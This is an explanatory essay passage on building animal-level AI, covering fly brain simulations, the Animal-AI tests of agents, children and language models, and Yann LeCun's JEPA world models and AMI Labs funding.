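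Amateurs quickly began using the new map. Within two days, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, had connected it to a fly in the video game *Minecraft* with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Other simulated flies soon appeared to play *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a fly's brain turning sensation into action. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained so heavily on one song that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of visual input. In other projects, people attached a flexible learning program to the simulated brain, and that program could perform the task whether or not the brain's wiring helped. Shiu's shuffling test would be a good check for all of them, because if a fly with scrambled wiring performs just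 as well, the wiring map isn't contributing anything.

In *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist describes a more complete loop. A webcam supplies the simulated fly's vision, and its motor neurons drive a small walking machine, whose motion sensors send signals back to the fly's sense of balance. But the program reduces the activity of the leg neurons to two numbers, the speeds of the left and right motors, so the machine doesn't walk the way a fly does. Similarly, according to the subtitle of *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes still work with engineered actuators but "coordination needs stand-ins".

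Reinforcement learning can produce realistic movement without a wiring map. Eon Systems cites a separate simulated fly that learned to walk and fly with this method. It would probably work better for anyone who only wants a machine that moves like a fly, while copying the nervous system is more useful for finding out how a real fly moves.

### Who would pay for a bee's brain?

Some people who compare AI with animals argue that a faithful copy of a honeybee's brain may arrive after human-level AI, because there is so little money in it. The order looks right so far. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody has a working copy of a bee's brain. But the explanation needs checking, because a lack of money isn't the only thing that could have delayed the copy.

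Running the simulation is one of the cheaper parts of the work. The hobbyist's computer, which has a gaming graphics card, simulates all 166,700 fly neurons about one and a half times faster than real time. It updates each neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. If each update takes a few operations, that is a few times Shor's central estimate of the operations needed to decide when a neuron fires. A bee has about six times as many neurons, so an equally simple model of its brain would probably run on a larger computer that a university department could easily afford.

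Making the map used to be the main obstacle. An early estimate put the work of tracing a fly's neurons by hand at 5,000 person-years, according to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Scientists Unveil the Biggest, Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain*. With AI doing most of the tracing, the male fly took 44, according to MRC LMB. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a bee would take

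$$44 \times \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{166{,}700} \approx 264 \text{ person-years}.$$

At $100,000 a year each, that is about $26 million, plus the cost of microscopes and computers. Science 2.0's *Connectome Howard Hughes Medical Institute has mapped the fruit fly brain* puts the cost of an earlier map, with only 25,000 neurons, at $40 million over 12 years. Even $100 million would be slightly more than the TSA requested for its dog teams in one year.

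Funders have paid to map small brains, but not because of what those brains can do. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Wellcome Trust and Britain's Medical Research Council were among the funders of the male fly map, and Google worked on it for a decade. They chose the fruit fly because biologists study it widely and can switch its neurons on and off, which is how Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions. MRC LMB expects the field to move on to the mouse and eventually to people, because of their importance for medicine, and does not mention the bee.

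Eon Systems has a commercial reason to simulate a fly, but it also treats the fly as a first step, so its investors don't need a market for simulated flies. Futurism reports that the company next wants to emulate a mouse, which has over 500 times as many neurons, and eventually a human.

The worm is the best evidence that money isn't the whole explanation. A map of its tiny nervous system has been available since 1986, and many laboratories study the worm, yet the map still doesn't predict its activity well. Scientists would also need to measure how strongly each connection works, what chemicals the neurons release and how they change with experience. More money would speed this up, but no one can predict when the necessary discoveries will come. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) thought that biologically detailed brain simulations were probably many years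 away and would be very inefficient to run.

A complete simulation of a bee's brain would also be an awkward product, because it would be built to work with a bee's eyes, wings and sense of smell, and to seek nectar. To get it to inspect a roof or carry a parcel, engineers would have to understand it well enough to change its goals, and by then they might be able to write a simpler program for the job. A company that needs a drone to fly down a corridor can already use a small camera and a rule that steers the drone so that both walls appear to move past at the same rate.

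## The Animal-AI tests of animal skills

The fly simulations copy an animal's nervous system in the hope of reproducing its behaviour, whereas psychologists who study animals usually give an animal a puzzle with food in it and see what it does. The Animal-AI project, run mainly by researchers at Cambridge and Imperial College London, gives the same kinds of puzzle to computer programs. Its tests are much less demanding than the embodied Turing test, because a program doesn't have to behave like any particular animal as long as it gets the food.

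*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the project as a way to fix a problem with how researchers were using games to test AI. Programs had beaten people at Go and StarCraft, but they were usually tested on the same game they had practised, so it was hard to tell whether they had learned anything they could use elsewhere. A good animal experiment avoids this problem. When psychologists put a rat in a maze to test its memory, they assume that it can walk and see, and that it wants food. They try to remove every way of succeeding that doesn't require memory, such as following a trail of scent. Often they count only the animal's first attempt.

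### A room with food in it

The Animal-AI environment is a simulated square room, 40 units on each side. The program controls a ball one unit wide, called the agent, which can move forwards or backwards and turn in steps of six degrees. The agent's only view of the room is through a camera at its height.

The food consists of coloured spheres. Green and yellow spheres give points, but touching a green one also ends the test, so the agent should collect any yellow ones first. A red sphere takes points away and ends the test. Red patches of floor do the same, while orange patches drain points for as long as the agent stays on them. Points also drain slowly with time, which gives the agent a reason to hurry, much as hunger does for an animal. Experimenters can add walls, tunnels, ramps and pushable boxes, make some of the walls transparent, and turn out the lights.

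In a laboratory, a person can stop a trial as soon as the animal has chosen one of two dishes. The simulation instead uses raised blue platforms. The agent can drop off a platform but can't climb back up, so it can't reverse its choice.

The team built 300 tests from these parts and made three versions of each, with small changes such as a different starting position. The 900 tests fall into ten levels, from food retrieval to causal reasoning. Beyret and colleagues write that nematode worms can solve some of the easiest, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest. A program's total score therefore doesn't correspond to any one animal.

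### Moving away from the food

The detour tests show how the designers try to rule out a shortcut. In one of them, the agent faces a piece of food behind a transparent wall:

1. The agent sees the food straight ahead and moves towards it.
2. It hits the wall. The camera still shows the food straight ahead, now slightly larger.
3. To make progress, the agent has to turn away, so the food slides to the edge of the picture or out of it, while points keep draining.
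4. Once it is past the end of the wall, the agent can turn back and collect the food.

For *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that relies mostly on the shortcut of steering towards anything green. It adds up the colours in the left and right halves of the picture, then moves towards food and away from red. The program passed 72.5% of the Y-maze tests, where the agent can usually see both branches and has to pick the one with the better food, but it passed none of the detour tests.

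It also passed none of the tests of object permanence, which means treating an object as still present when it is out of sight. In one later version of such a test, the agent can't move while a green ball drops behind a wall. By the time the agent can move, nothing green is in view, so a program can't find the ball by following colour. A program that wanders might still find it by luck, so the designers need many variations of the test.

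Chicks show object permanence when they are only a few days old, so they must either hatch with much of the ability or learn it from very little experience. As Crosby and colleagues explain, experimenters test this by letting a chick become attached to an object, as it would to its mother, and then moving the object out of sight. They check whether the chick searches for it in a sensible place. For example, they can put up two screens, one too small to hide the object, and vary their positions. If the chick still goes to the larger screen, it can't be relying on a rule such as "go to the nearest screen".

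### The 2019 competition

The project's first large trial was a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which 60 teams spent four months training agents. The teams knew which objects the tests would contain and could build any practice rooms they liked, but the tests were secret. When a team submitted an agent, the team learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

An experiment by Beyret and colleagues shows why secrecy mattered. They trained one agent on randomly generated mazes of two by two cells until it could solve 99% of them. It then solved 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of mazes with a scrambled layout and 41% of circular ones. A second agent, trained among randomly placed walls, had never seen a maze. It solved only 64% of the two-by-two mazes but 39% of the circular ones, almost as many as the first agent. Most of what the first agent had learned was useful only in mazes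 like those it had trained on.

The Animal-AI Olympics website lists the ten best teams' average score on each type of test. Weighting these by the number of tests gives an average for each level. (Some types are split between two of the first four levels, so those four figures assume that the teams did equally well on both parts.)

| Level | What the agent has to do | Tests passed by the ten best teams, on average |
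|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open room | 78% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better food | 62% |
| 3. Obstacles | Get around, over or through things | 22% |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching danger zones | 38% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Work out where unseen food must be | 30% |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier tasks in rooms with different colours | 36% |
| 7. Internal models | Keep going when the lights go out | 44% |
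| 8. Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 9% |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 43% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use objects as tools | 2% |

The best single result on object permanence was 23 tests passed out of 90, and on tool use it was 10 out of 90. The 43% for numerosity is weak evidence of counting, because many of those tests offer a choice between two sides, and the colour-following program passed 41% of them without being able to count.

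Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr. He trained it by reinforcement learning in rooms he designed by hand, watched where it went wrong, and changed the rooms and rewards. He also gave it a small reward for moving upwards, because some tests required it to climb ramps. This helped in some places and hurt in others. In a later test, where the food had dropped into a hole, Trrrrr spent its time circling on a large ramp.

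Failures like this make the scores hard to interpret. Crosby and colleagues found that many agents didn't recognise food in the top half of the picture, probably because they had been trained mostly with food on the ground. These agents did badly on tests of gravity and support, in which food often sits on top of something. The colour-following program passed 41% of those tests, more than the 31% average of the entrants that beat it overall. A psychologist who saw only the scores might conclude that the entrants didn't understand gravity, when many hadn't recognised the food. An experimenter can usually assume that a rat knows what food looks like.

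### Entrants against children

Nobody had yet checked how hard the tests were for people, though Beyret and colleagues had stated that human performance was close to 100%. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned four tests from each level into an online game and recruited children aged 6 to 10 to play it. Fifty-nine children finished all 40 tests. The team excluded the seven who had failed most of the first level and applied the same rule to the competition entrants, which left 52 children and 30 entrants.

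On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the entrants earned 34%. The children's average was below the pass mark, so the tests were harder than the designers had assumed. Still, at least six children passed each test. Older children didn't do significantly better than younger ones. Experience with video games seemed to matter more than age, which suggests that the scores partly measured skill with the controls.

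The gap between entrants and children varied widely by level. A randomly chosen entrant has about a 43% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen child on preferences. The chance is 3% on obstacles and 5% on object permanence. It is 25% on causal reasoning, mainly because the children did badly there too.

The two best entrants, Trrrrr and Ironbar, both failed a detour test much like the one above. They ran into the transparent wall and kept pushing towards the food they could see. The entrants also did significantly worse at finding food in an oddly coloured room than in an ordinary one, although the colour should have made no difference.

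Some differences between the two groups had little to do with intelligence. The children had twice as long for each test and could learn from one test to the next. The entrants received an exact reading of their own speed, while the children had to watch a display. The exact reading may be why Trrrrr and Ironbar beat the average child on some tests in which the lights went out.

The larger problem is that the study compared programs with children, while the project is about animals. Animals have passed many of the original tests, but with real food and apparatus, and a simulated copy can be much harder. Human infants can pull a string to get something they want at about 42 weeks old, and gorilla infants can at about 26 weeks. Most of the 6- to 10-year-olds failed the Animal-AI version. The agent can't grasp or pull, so the player has to push a large hook from the far side, often while facing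 away from the food. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a child doesn't understand hooks, and it may be equally weak evidence about a program.

Researchers could in principle compare programs with animals directly. Voudouris and colleagues suggest using touchscreens, joysticks or a real arena built to match the simulated one, and other researchers have already had chimpanzees look for hidden fruit in a virtual world. Until someone tests animals on the Animal-AI tasks, the scores can't show whether a program matches a chick or a crow.

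### More practice, and a simple rival

The entrants might have failed because they had practised on the wrong things. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) gave their own agents a large advantage by training them on the tests, which were public by then. The agents practised on one version of each of the 300 tests, for 25 million steps in total, and then took all 900 versions.

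One agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The other was Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model and had recently achieved the best results in the video game *Minecraft*. The team worked out where each would have placed if it had entered the competition, along with two agents that learned nothing:

| Agent | Place out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-v3 | 25th |
| Hand-written rules | 27th |
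| Random moves | 60th |
| PPO | 61st |

Dreamer-v3 beat random moves on only four levels: food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal models. Its world model didn't help it find hidden food or get around obstacles, even though Dreamer-v3 had practised on a third of the tests.

The hand-written agent sends out 45 rays across the view ahead and heads for any food they hit. If it gets stuck, it moves forwards while turning left or right at random. This is hardly more complicated than the two behaviours that ran the first Roomba, yet it would have beaten more than half the entrants. However, vision was easier for this agent, since each ray gives it the type of object hit and the distance to it.

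PPO's last place is more surprising, because both Trrrrr and Ironbar used versions of it. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps, but Ironbar trained for only 20 million, fewer than the PPO agent that did worse than chance, so the amount of practice can't explain the difference. Both designers modified the method, but the rooms they chose for practice probably mattered a lot.

A smaller experiment by the same team supports this. They simulated the chamber that Skinner used with animals, in which pressing a button released food. When PPO started each attempt at a random place in the room, it never learned to press the button. Dreamer-v3 did learn, and it did even better when training first placed it right in front of the button and then moved the starting point back in stages. Animal trainers similarly reward small steps towards the behaviour they want.

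Despite these results, learning programs may be able to acquire object permanence. Voudouris and colleagues point to other networks that had already made significant progress at tracking hidden objects. They suggest that longer training and a better sequence of lessons could raise the scores.

### Language models at the controls

*A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) gave the same 40 tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of these three language models had been trained for the task. After each move, the model received a picture of the room and a number showing its remaining health. It replied with a short script made from three commands. "Go" moved the agent a chosen distance, "Turn" rotated it by a chosen angle, and "Think" let the model write out its reasoning without moving.

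Each model had three attempts at each test, or 12 per level. The results by level were:

- On food retrieval and preferences, the models passed some of the tests.
- On spatial reasoning, generalisation and object permanence, they had occasional successes.
- On obstacles, object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning, they did about as well as the ten best competition entrants, but everyone's pass rates there were very low.
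- On no level did they beat those entrants, and the children did better than the models on every level.

With only 12 attempts, one extra pass changes a model's score by about 8 percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little. In a second experiment, the team added a worked example to the instructions and repeated the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on preferences and obstacles, while Gemini got worse on both. Claude improved on preferences, got slightly worse on food retrieval and stayed the same on obstacles. These mixed results look more like noise than a benefit from the example.

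Steering by script was a serious handicap. The model saw nothing while a script was running, so if it turned 180 degrees to look behind it, it could miss food that was directly to its right. The models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then went just past it. The instructions may have made this worse, because they told the models never to turn by less than 25 degrees. If the agent is pointing 10 degrees to one side of food that is 15 units away, it will miss the centre of the food by about

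$$15 \times \tan 10^{\circ} \approx 2.6 \text{ units},$$

more than twice the agent's own width. To correct this while following the instructions, the model has to turn too far and then turn back, for example 42 degrees one way and 30 the other. That can use up two scripts, and the limit was 30 per test. Children and competition entrants could adjust their course at every moment.

The team imposed most of these limits to save money. It would have cost too much to ask a model for a decision at every moment, or to keep all 40 tests in its memory so that it could learn from one to the next, as the children did. But the team also gave the models help that a rat does not get, telling them in the instructions that some walls were transparent, that food might be behind them and that the lights might go out. The children had some help too, from a two-minute video.

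These results are for models from 2024. Berman and colleagues found that newer language models have improved quickly at steering simulated robots, so the Animal-AI scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Pouring water into another glass

Another way to avoid the steering problem is to show a model a scene and ask about it. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 112 vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. They tested whether the models understand that an amount can stay the same while its appearance changes, as the psychologist Jean Piaget famously did with children.

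In one set of videos, someone pours a liquid into a glass of a different shape, and the model has to answer whether the amount is still the same. Other videos use coins, straws and playdough to test number, length and size. The model gets 3 to 16 frames from each video and picks one of three answers: the two amounts are equal, the first is larger, or the second is larger.

A model that always answered "the same" would score 100% on these 192 videos, so the team made 192 matching videos in which the amount does change. The same model would score zero on the second set, and 50% overall.

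Across both sets, the models scored between about 20% and 69%, with most only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing. Six people who answered a sample of the questions scored 98%. Most models got 40% to 80% right when the amount stayed the same and 10% to 40% when it changed. Models that did better on one set tended to do worse on the other. Luo and colleagues found that 82 of the 112 models got both videos in a pair right less than 10% of the time, while the rate expected from guessing is one in nine, or about 11%.

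Showing the models more frames or encouraging them to think about the change didn't help. The title's "cannot" is too strong as a general claim, because the study covers a particular group of models and later ones might learn. But the results are good evidence that most of these models relied on a default answer instead of following what happened in the video.

The test sets a fairly high human standard, since people solve such problems reliably only from late childhood. The skill builds on simpler ones such as object permanence, so a model that fails the test may still be better than a chick at keeping track of a hidden object.

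### What a partial score predicts

An overall score on tests like these is a poor guide to what a machine will do next. Trrrrr earned 48.8% of the available points on the 40 tests, and Ironbar earned 49.0%. But on food retrieval, Ironbar did better than about 97% of the children, and Trrrrr did better than 46%. On object permanence, Ironbar did better than about a quarter of the children, while Trrrrr was at the bottom of their range. Someone choosing between the two for a particular job would need the separate scores.

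*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) takes a more systematic approach, using the results of 68 agents on 69 of the competition's tests to estimate each agent's abilities and then predict its performance from them. This works only if an agent has stable abilities to estimate. Trrrrr passed one detour test and failed another that differed only in where the agent and the food started. Of two tests that rewarded waiting for better food, Trrrrr passed only one and Ironbar passed only the other. Passing a single test is therefore weak evidence of the skill it is named after, much weaker than passing many variations of it. Crosby and colleagues found that even the best agents passed many variations only on the introductory tests and some of the mazes.

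A high score on separate skills can also hide how unreliable a machine would be at a whole job. Suppose that fetching a cup from another room takes ten steps, and a robot gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and it can't recover from any of them, it completes the job only

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

of the time. The factory buyers Moravec described wanted six months without a serious mistake. No entrant in the competition came close to that kind of reliability on anything beyond the simplest tasks.

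The tests also leave out much of the work of operating a physical body. The agent is a ball that can't fall over, drop anything or wear out its motors. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) presents a version of the environment in which the agent has limbs, so it must control a body as well as solve the puzzle. This version is still a simulation, and a company would have to get the skill to work on a real machine.

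A machine can also score low and still be useful if its job doesn't require the skills being tested. The first Roomba would have failed nearly all of these tests, but it sold in the millions. The language models in the 2024 trial were already popular commercial products, and their customers had little reason to care whether the models could find a ball behind a wall.

The failures are more informative for a machine that has to navigate unfamiliar places. A robot that keeps pushing against a transparent wall will probably have trouble with glass doors. One that gets lost when the walls change colour might need retraining for every new building. Factories turned down early mobile robots for a similar reason.

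## Yann LeCun's house-cat standard and AMI Labs

Yann LeCun argues that no machine can do what a 10-year-old or even a house cat can, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His view fits the finding that programs get stuck behind transparent walls. LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design still common in image recognition, in the late 1980s, and later spent 12 years at Meta, Facebook's owner. In November 2025 he told Meta he was leaving, and he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris.

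LeCun also told the BBC in 2026 that language models will never lead to human-like intelligence "or even animal-like intelligence", in an interview that SigmaLive's *The future of AI* reprints. If he is right, companies that went straight for human-level work will have to go back and build AI that matches a cat's intelligence first.

### Why a cat would need a world model

His argument has three premises:

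1. The physical world is continuous, and much of what happens in it is unpredictable. A language model can score every word in its dictionary as a possible next word, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video.
2. Text leaves out most of what a creature needs to know to get around in that world, so learning to predict text doesn't teach it.
3. To act sensibly in a new situation, a machine has to work out what each possible action would lead to. That takes a model of consequences, which LeCun says language models lack.

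He illustrates the unpredictability by holding a pen upright on its tip. Even a toddler knows that it will topple when he lets go, and nobody would bother to guess which way. But a program that has to predict the next picture pixel by pixel can't leave the direction out. Suppose the pen is equally likely to fall left or right. Take a pixel that the pen will cover only if it falls left, and give it the value 1 if the pen is there and 0 if it isn't. If the program predicts a value $p$ and its penalty is the square of its error, the average penalty is

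$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2,$$

which is smallest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The program therefore does best by drawing a half-faded pen on both sides, which is a picture of something that never happens. Video generators get around this by inventing plausible details, a remedy LeCun rejects in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

The pen is a weaker example against language models. A chatbot can answer that the pen will fall over but nobody can say which way, because words can easily leave out detail. Huxiu makes a similar comparison with a glass that someone knocks off a table. A child of five or six says that the glass broke, while the chatbot gives a tedious but correct explanation of potential energy and stress waves.

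Huxiu also describes better evidence that text leaves something out. In a 2024 study, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model could give a sensible route between two places but did very badly when it had to make a detour, because it had learned descriptions of journeys without learning a usable map of the city.

LeCun's own evidence is a comparison of quantities. He puts all the text on the internet at about $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take one person about 400,000 years to read, and says that a four-year-old has already taken in as much by eye. If the child has been awake for 11 hours a day, or about 16,000 hours in all, that means

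$$\frac{10^{14}}{16{,}000 \times 3{,}600} \approx 1.7 \text{ million bytes per second}.$$

This is plausible. Moravec described the retina as sending signals about a million patches ten times a second, which comes to 1.25 million bytes per second at one bit per signal. But a byte count treats an hour of staring at the ceiling the same as an hour of watching someone pour water.

The claim that planning needs a model of consequences is the least controversial of the three. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small model of the world and of its own possible actions, so people can try out a choice before making it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s. He called LeCun's proposal "about as novel and ingenious as suggesting that mathematics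 could be useful for physics".

Some animal skills don't seem to need such a model. Brooks's robots avoided obstacles without one, and the robot built by Tao and colleagues turns sensor readings directly into motor commands and runs about as fast as a house cat can sprint. The argument is stronger for things a cat has to plan, such as getting onto a high shelf by way of a chair.

### Predicting a description instead of a picture

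LeCun's more distinctive idea is his proposal for how a machine should learn its world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent its input. A JEPA system predicts the encoding of the missing or future part of a scene without having to generate an image of it.

Meta's main test of the idea on video was V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built with LeCun as a co-author. Training starts by hiding patches of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into an encoding, and another, the predictor, guesses the encoding of the hidden patches. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error

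$$\left\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the video with patches missing, $y$ is the whole video, $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, counting only the hidden patches.

Nobody specifies what the encoder should record. If it records the position of every blade of grass in a field, the predictor will get many of them wrong and the error will rise. Training therefore favours encodings of predictable things, such as the path of a moving object. A good encoding of the fallen pen would record that it is lying down and leave out which way it fell.

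If the encoder gave every video the same encoding, prediction would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, the target encodings come from a copy of the encoder, $\bar{E}$, which training doesn't adjust directly. Instead, the copy's settings are a slow-moving average of the encoder's.

Brooks's objection to all-purpose descriptions still applies, because an encoder that has learned to drop unpredictable details may drop one that a particular task requires. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using these encodings can plan only as well as the information in them allows.

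### What the robot arms could do

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and a million still images. The encoder was good at recognising motion. With a small classifier added, it identified the action in 77.3% of clips in a test where a single frame usually isn't enough. Given a video of someone cooking, it also made five guesses about what the cook would do one second later. The right action was among them 39.7% of the time, against 27.6% for the best earlier system.

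A robot needs to predict the effects of its own movements, not just what a cook will do next. The team therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm steered by remote control, together with the recorded movements of its hand. The predictor received no rewards and no labels for the task or for whether an attempt had succeeded.

To use the system, someone supplies a photograph of the result they want. The arm then works towards it as follows:

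1. The encoder produces encodings of the photograph and of the current camera picture.
2. The program draws 800 possible hand movements at random, and the predictor estimates the encoding that each would lead to.
3. The program keeps the movements whose predicted encodings are nearest to the goal's, draws 800 more like them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
4. The arm makes the resulting movement, which can be up to about 13 cm. The camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

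In symbols, the program looks for the movement $a$ that minimises

$$\left\lVert P(a, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\rVert_1,$$

where $z$ is the encoding of the current picture and $s$ is the position of the hand.

The team tried this in two laboratories absent from the training data and compared it with Octo, a network that learns to copy recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on more than a million recordings, plus the full collection from which the V-JEPA 2 team took its 62 hours. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

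| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grip a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grip a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did much better than Octo on most tasks with far less robot data, which is good evidence for learning from ordinary video first. Oddly, though, the arm succeeded far more often at picking up a box and putting it somewhere else than at just gripping it, even though the first task requires the grip. The two tests used different goal photographs, and details like that probably affected the results a great deal.

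The team also did some of the planning by choosing the photographs. For the pick-and-place tasks, it supplied one picture of the object in the gripper, one of it near its destination and one of it in place. A cat can catch a mouse without being shown the intermediate steps. Without the intermediate pictures, the program would have to search much longer sequences of movements, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With only ten options per step, the 18 steps the team allowed for a pick-and-place task would give $10^{18}$ sequences. The predictor's errors also build up as it predicts further ahead.

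Even with this help, the arm needed 16 seconds on one gaming graphics card to choose each movement, or nearly five minutes of computing for 18 movements. The team also tried planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip maker Nvidia. It took four minutes per movement, or more than an hour for 18, and never completed a pick-and-place task. Because Cosmos was so slow, the team used it to evaluate only 80 possible movements per round. The comparison therefore shows that planning by generating video takes a lot of computing, but not that it is inherently less accurate.

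The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. The researchers had to try several positions by hand before they found one that worked.

These results also weaken LeCun's comparison with the four-year-old. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as the child has been awake and still couldn't reliably pick up a box, so a shortage of video can't be the whole problem. Children also handle things and see what happens, while V-JEPA 2 had only 62 hours of robot data as a substitute for that experience.

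### Has anyone got closer to the cat?

LeCun says AMI's video models can already detect when something physically impossible happens. A JEPA model could do this by measuring how far the new encoding is from the one it predicted. That would be a step towards object permanence, though noticing that a ball has vanished is easier than going to look for it.

On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study comparing a small, well-trained model with a language model 660 times larger. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that they concluded the small model forms a better picture of the world. This supports LeCun's view that making language models bigger is an inefficient way to learn about the world. But a better picture doesn't guarantee better behaviour. V-JEPA 2 outperformed other models at recognising motion but gripped the box in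 five of 20 attempts.

There is no agreed test of cat-level intelligence, so it is hard to say how far any of this is from a cat. LeCun doesn't always use the same animal. He told the BBC that no robot understands the physical world nearly as well as a rat, and the summary of a podcast interview, *EP20* (2025), describes reaching the level of a dog as his hardest problem. He also cites the lack of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, in any conditions, though driving doesn't test for cat-level intelligence. Without a list of tasks and pass marks, LeCun could still say that a very capable household robot falls short of a cat because it can't catch a mouse.

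Robots that use language models are improving too. Berman and colleagues found that newer language models were quickly getting better at steering simulated robots, although LeCun calls such models "largely hopeless for robotics". Many companies now build on vision-language-action models, which take in pictures and instructions and produce movements. The only model of this kind in Meta's comparison was Octo, which dates from 2024, so beating it is weak evidence of how Meta's model would compare with those that companies are training now.

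The two approaches may also be combined in one machine. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model to answer questions about videos, and the combined system achieved the best results for its size on several tests. They also suggest giving the robot its goals in language, since people would rather describe a goal, such as a clean table, than provide a photograph of it.

Mathematics is a more serious problem for LeCun's account of language models. He told the BBC that they accumulate knowledge and can "regurgitate" it, but have no underlying understanding. Yet Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when there was no existing proof to regurgitate. LeCun accepts that language models are very good at coding and mathematics, which he regards as well-defined, predictable problems. His narrower claim about the physical world survives,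 but it no longer supports his view that the models aren't "particularly smart".

When asked whether there is a market for language models, LeCun answered "Yes" in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview from a firm that has invested in AMI. A company can sell AI for programming or legal research without waiting for AI to match a cat.

### What AMI's investors are buying

In March 2026 AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The lead investors were Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which manages Jeff Bezos's wealth. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and the French state investment bank Bpifrance also took part. AMI Labs raised more than 30 times what Seegrid had earned from its first 300 trucks, at a valuation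 close to iRobot's in 2021.

AMI had no product to sell. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company starts with fundamental research and isn't the kind of start-up that can release something in three months and have revenue in six. LeCun told the BBC that AMI would spend the rest of 2026 refining its model and hoped to see it in use in 2027, at first in industry.

He expects early uses to include controlling factories, engines and other complex systems. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* also names biomedical companies and robot makers as intended customers. Nabla, the health technology company that LeBrun used to run, has preferential access to AMI's technology, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*.

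Predicting what a chemical plant will do when someone opens a valve is a different task from jumping or hunting, but the same method could apply to both, since each involves predicting the effects of an action from sensor readings. Factories already use software that plans this way, with equations that engineers wrote for the particular plant. AMI will have to do better than those equations, or match them for less money.

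LeCun's larger aim is to build what he calls "general generic intelligence systems", which a customer could apply to almost anything with very little extra training. AMI plans to base them on a "universal world model" but has no firm date for it. Investors are therefore funding a general-purpose system, and animal-like understanding is a stage on the way, as the fly is for Eon Systems.

The price makes more sense on that basis. With the new money, AMI was worth $4.53 billion. If success meant a company worth $10 billion, perhaps from selling control software to factories, investors would break even only if the chance of success were at least

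$$\frac{4.53}{10} \approx 45\%,$$

which is a lot to expect of basic research. If success meant a general system and a company worth $500 billion, a chance of about 1% would be enough. Both values are only illustrations, and the sum ignores the wait and any later fundraising. It also explains how an investor could doubt most of LeCun's argument and still put money in. He says that AI companies recruit the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can afford to try anything else, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. If he is right about that, a different approach faces less competition.

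Training a model like V-JEPA 2 would use very little of AMI Labs' money. The team estimates that its largest training run took the equivalent of one data-centre chip running for about seven years, or roughly $125,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Larger models, failed experiments and researchers' salaries cost far more. LeCun said that leaving Meta would let him share development costs with other companies, according to *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*. Factories, hospitals and robot makers could all use the same model and share its fixed cost, whereas iRobot could not spread the cost of a gutter cleaner across such different customers.

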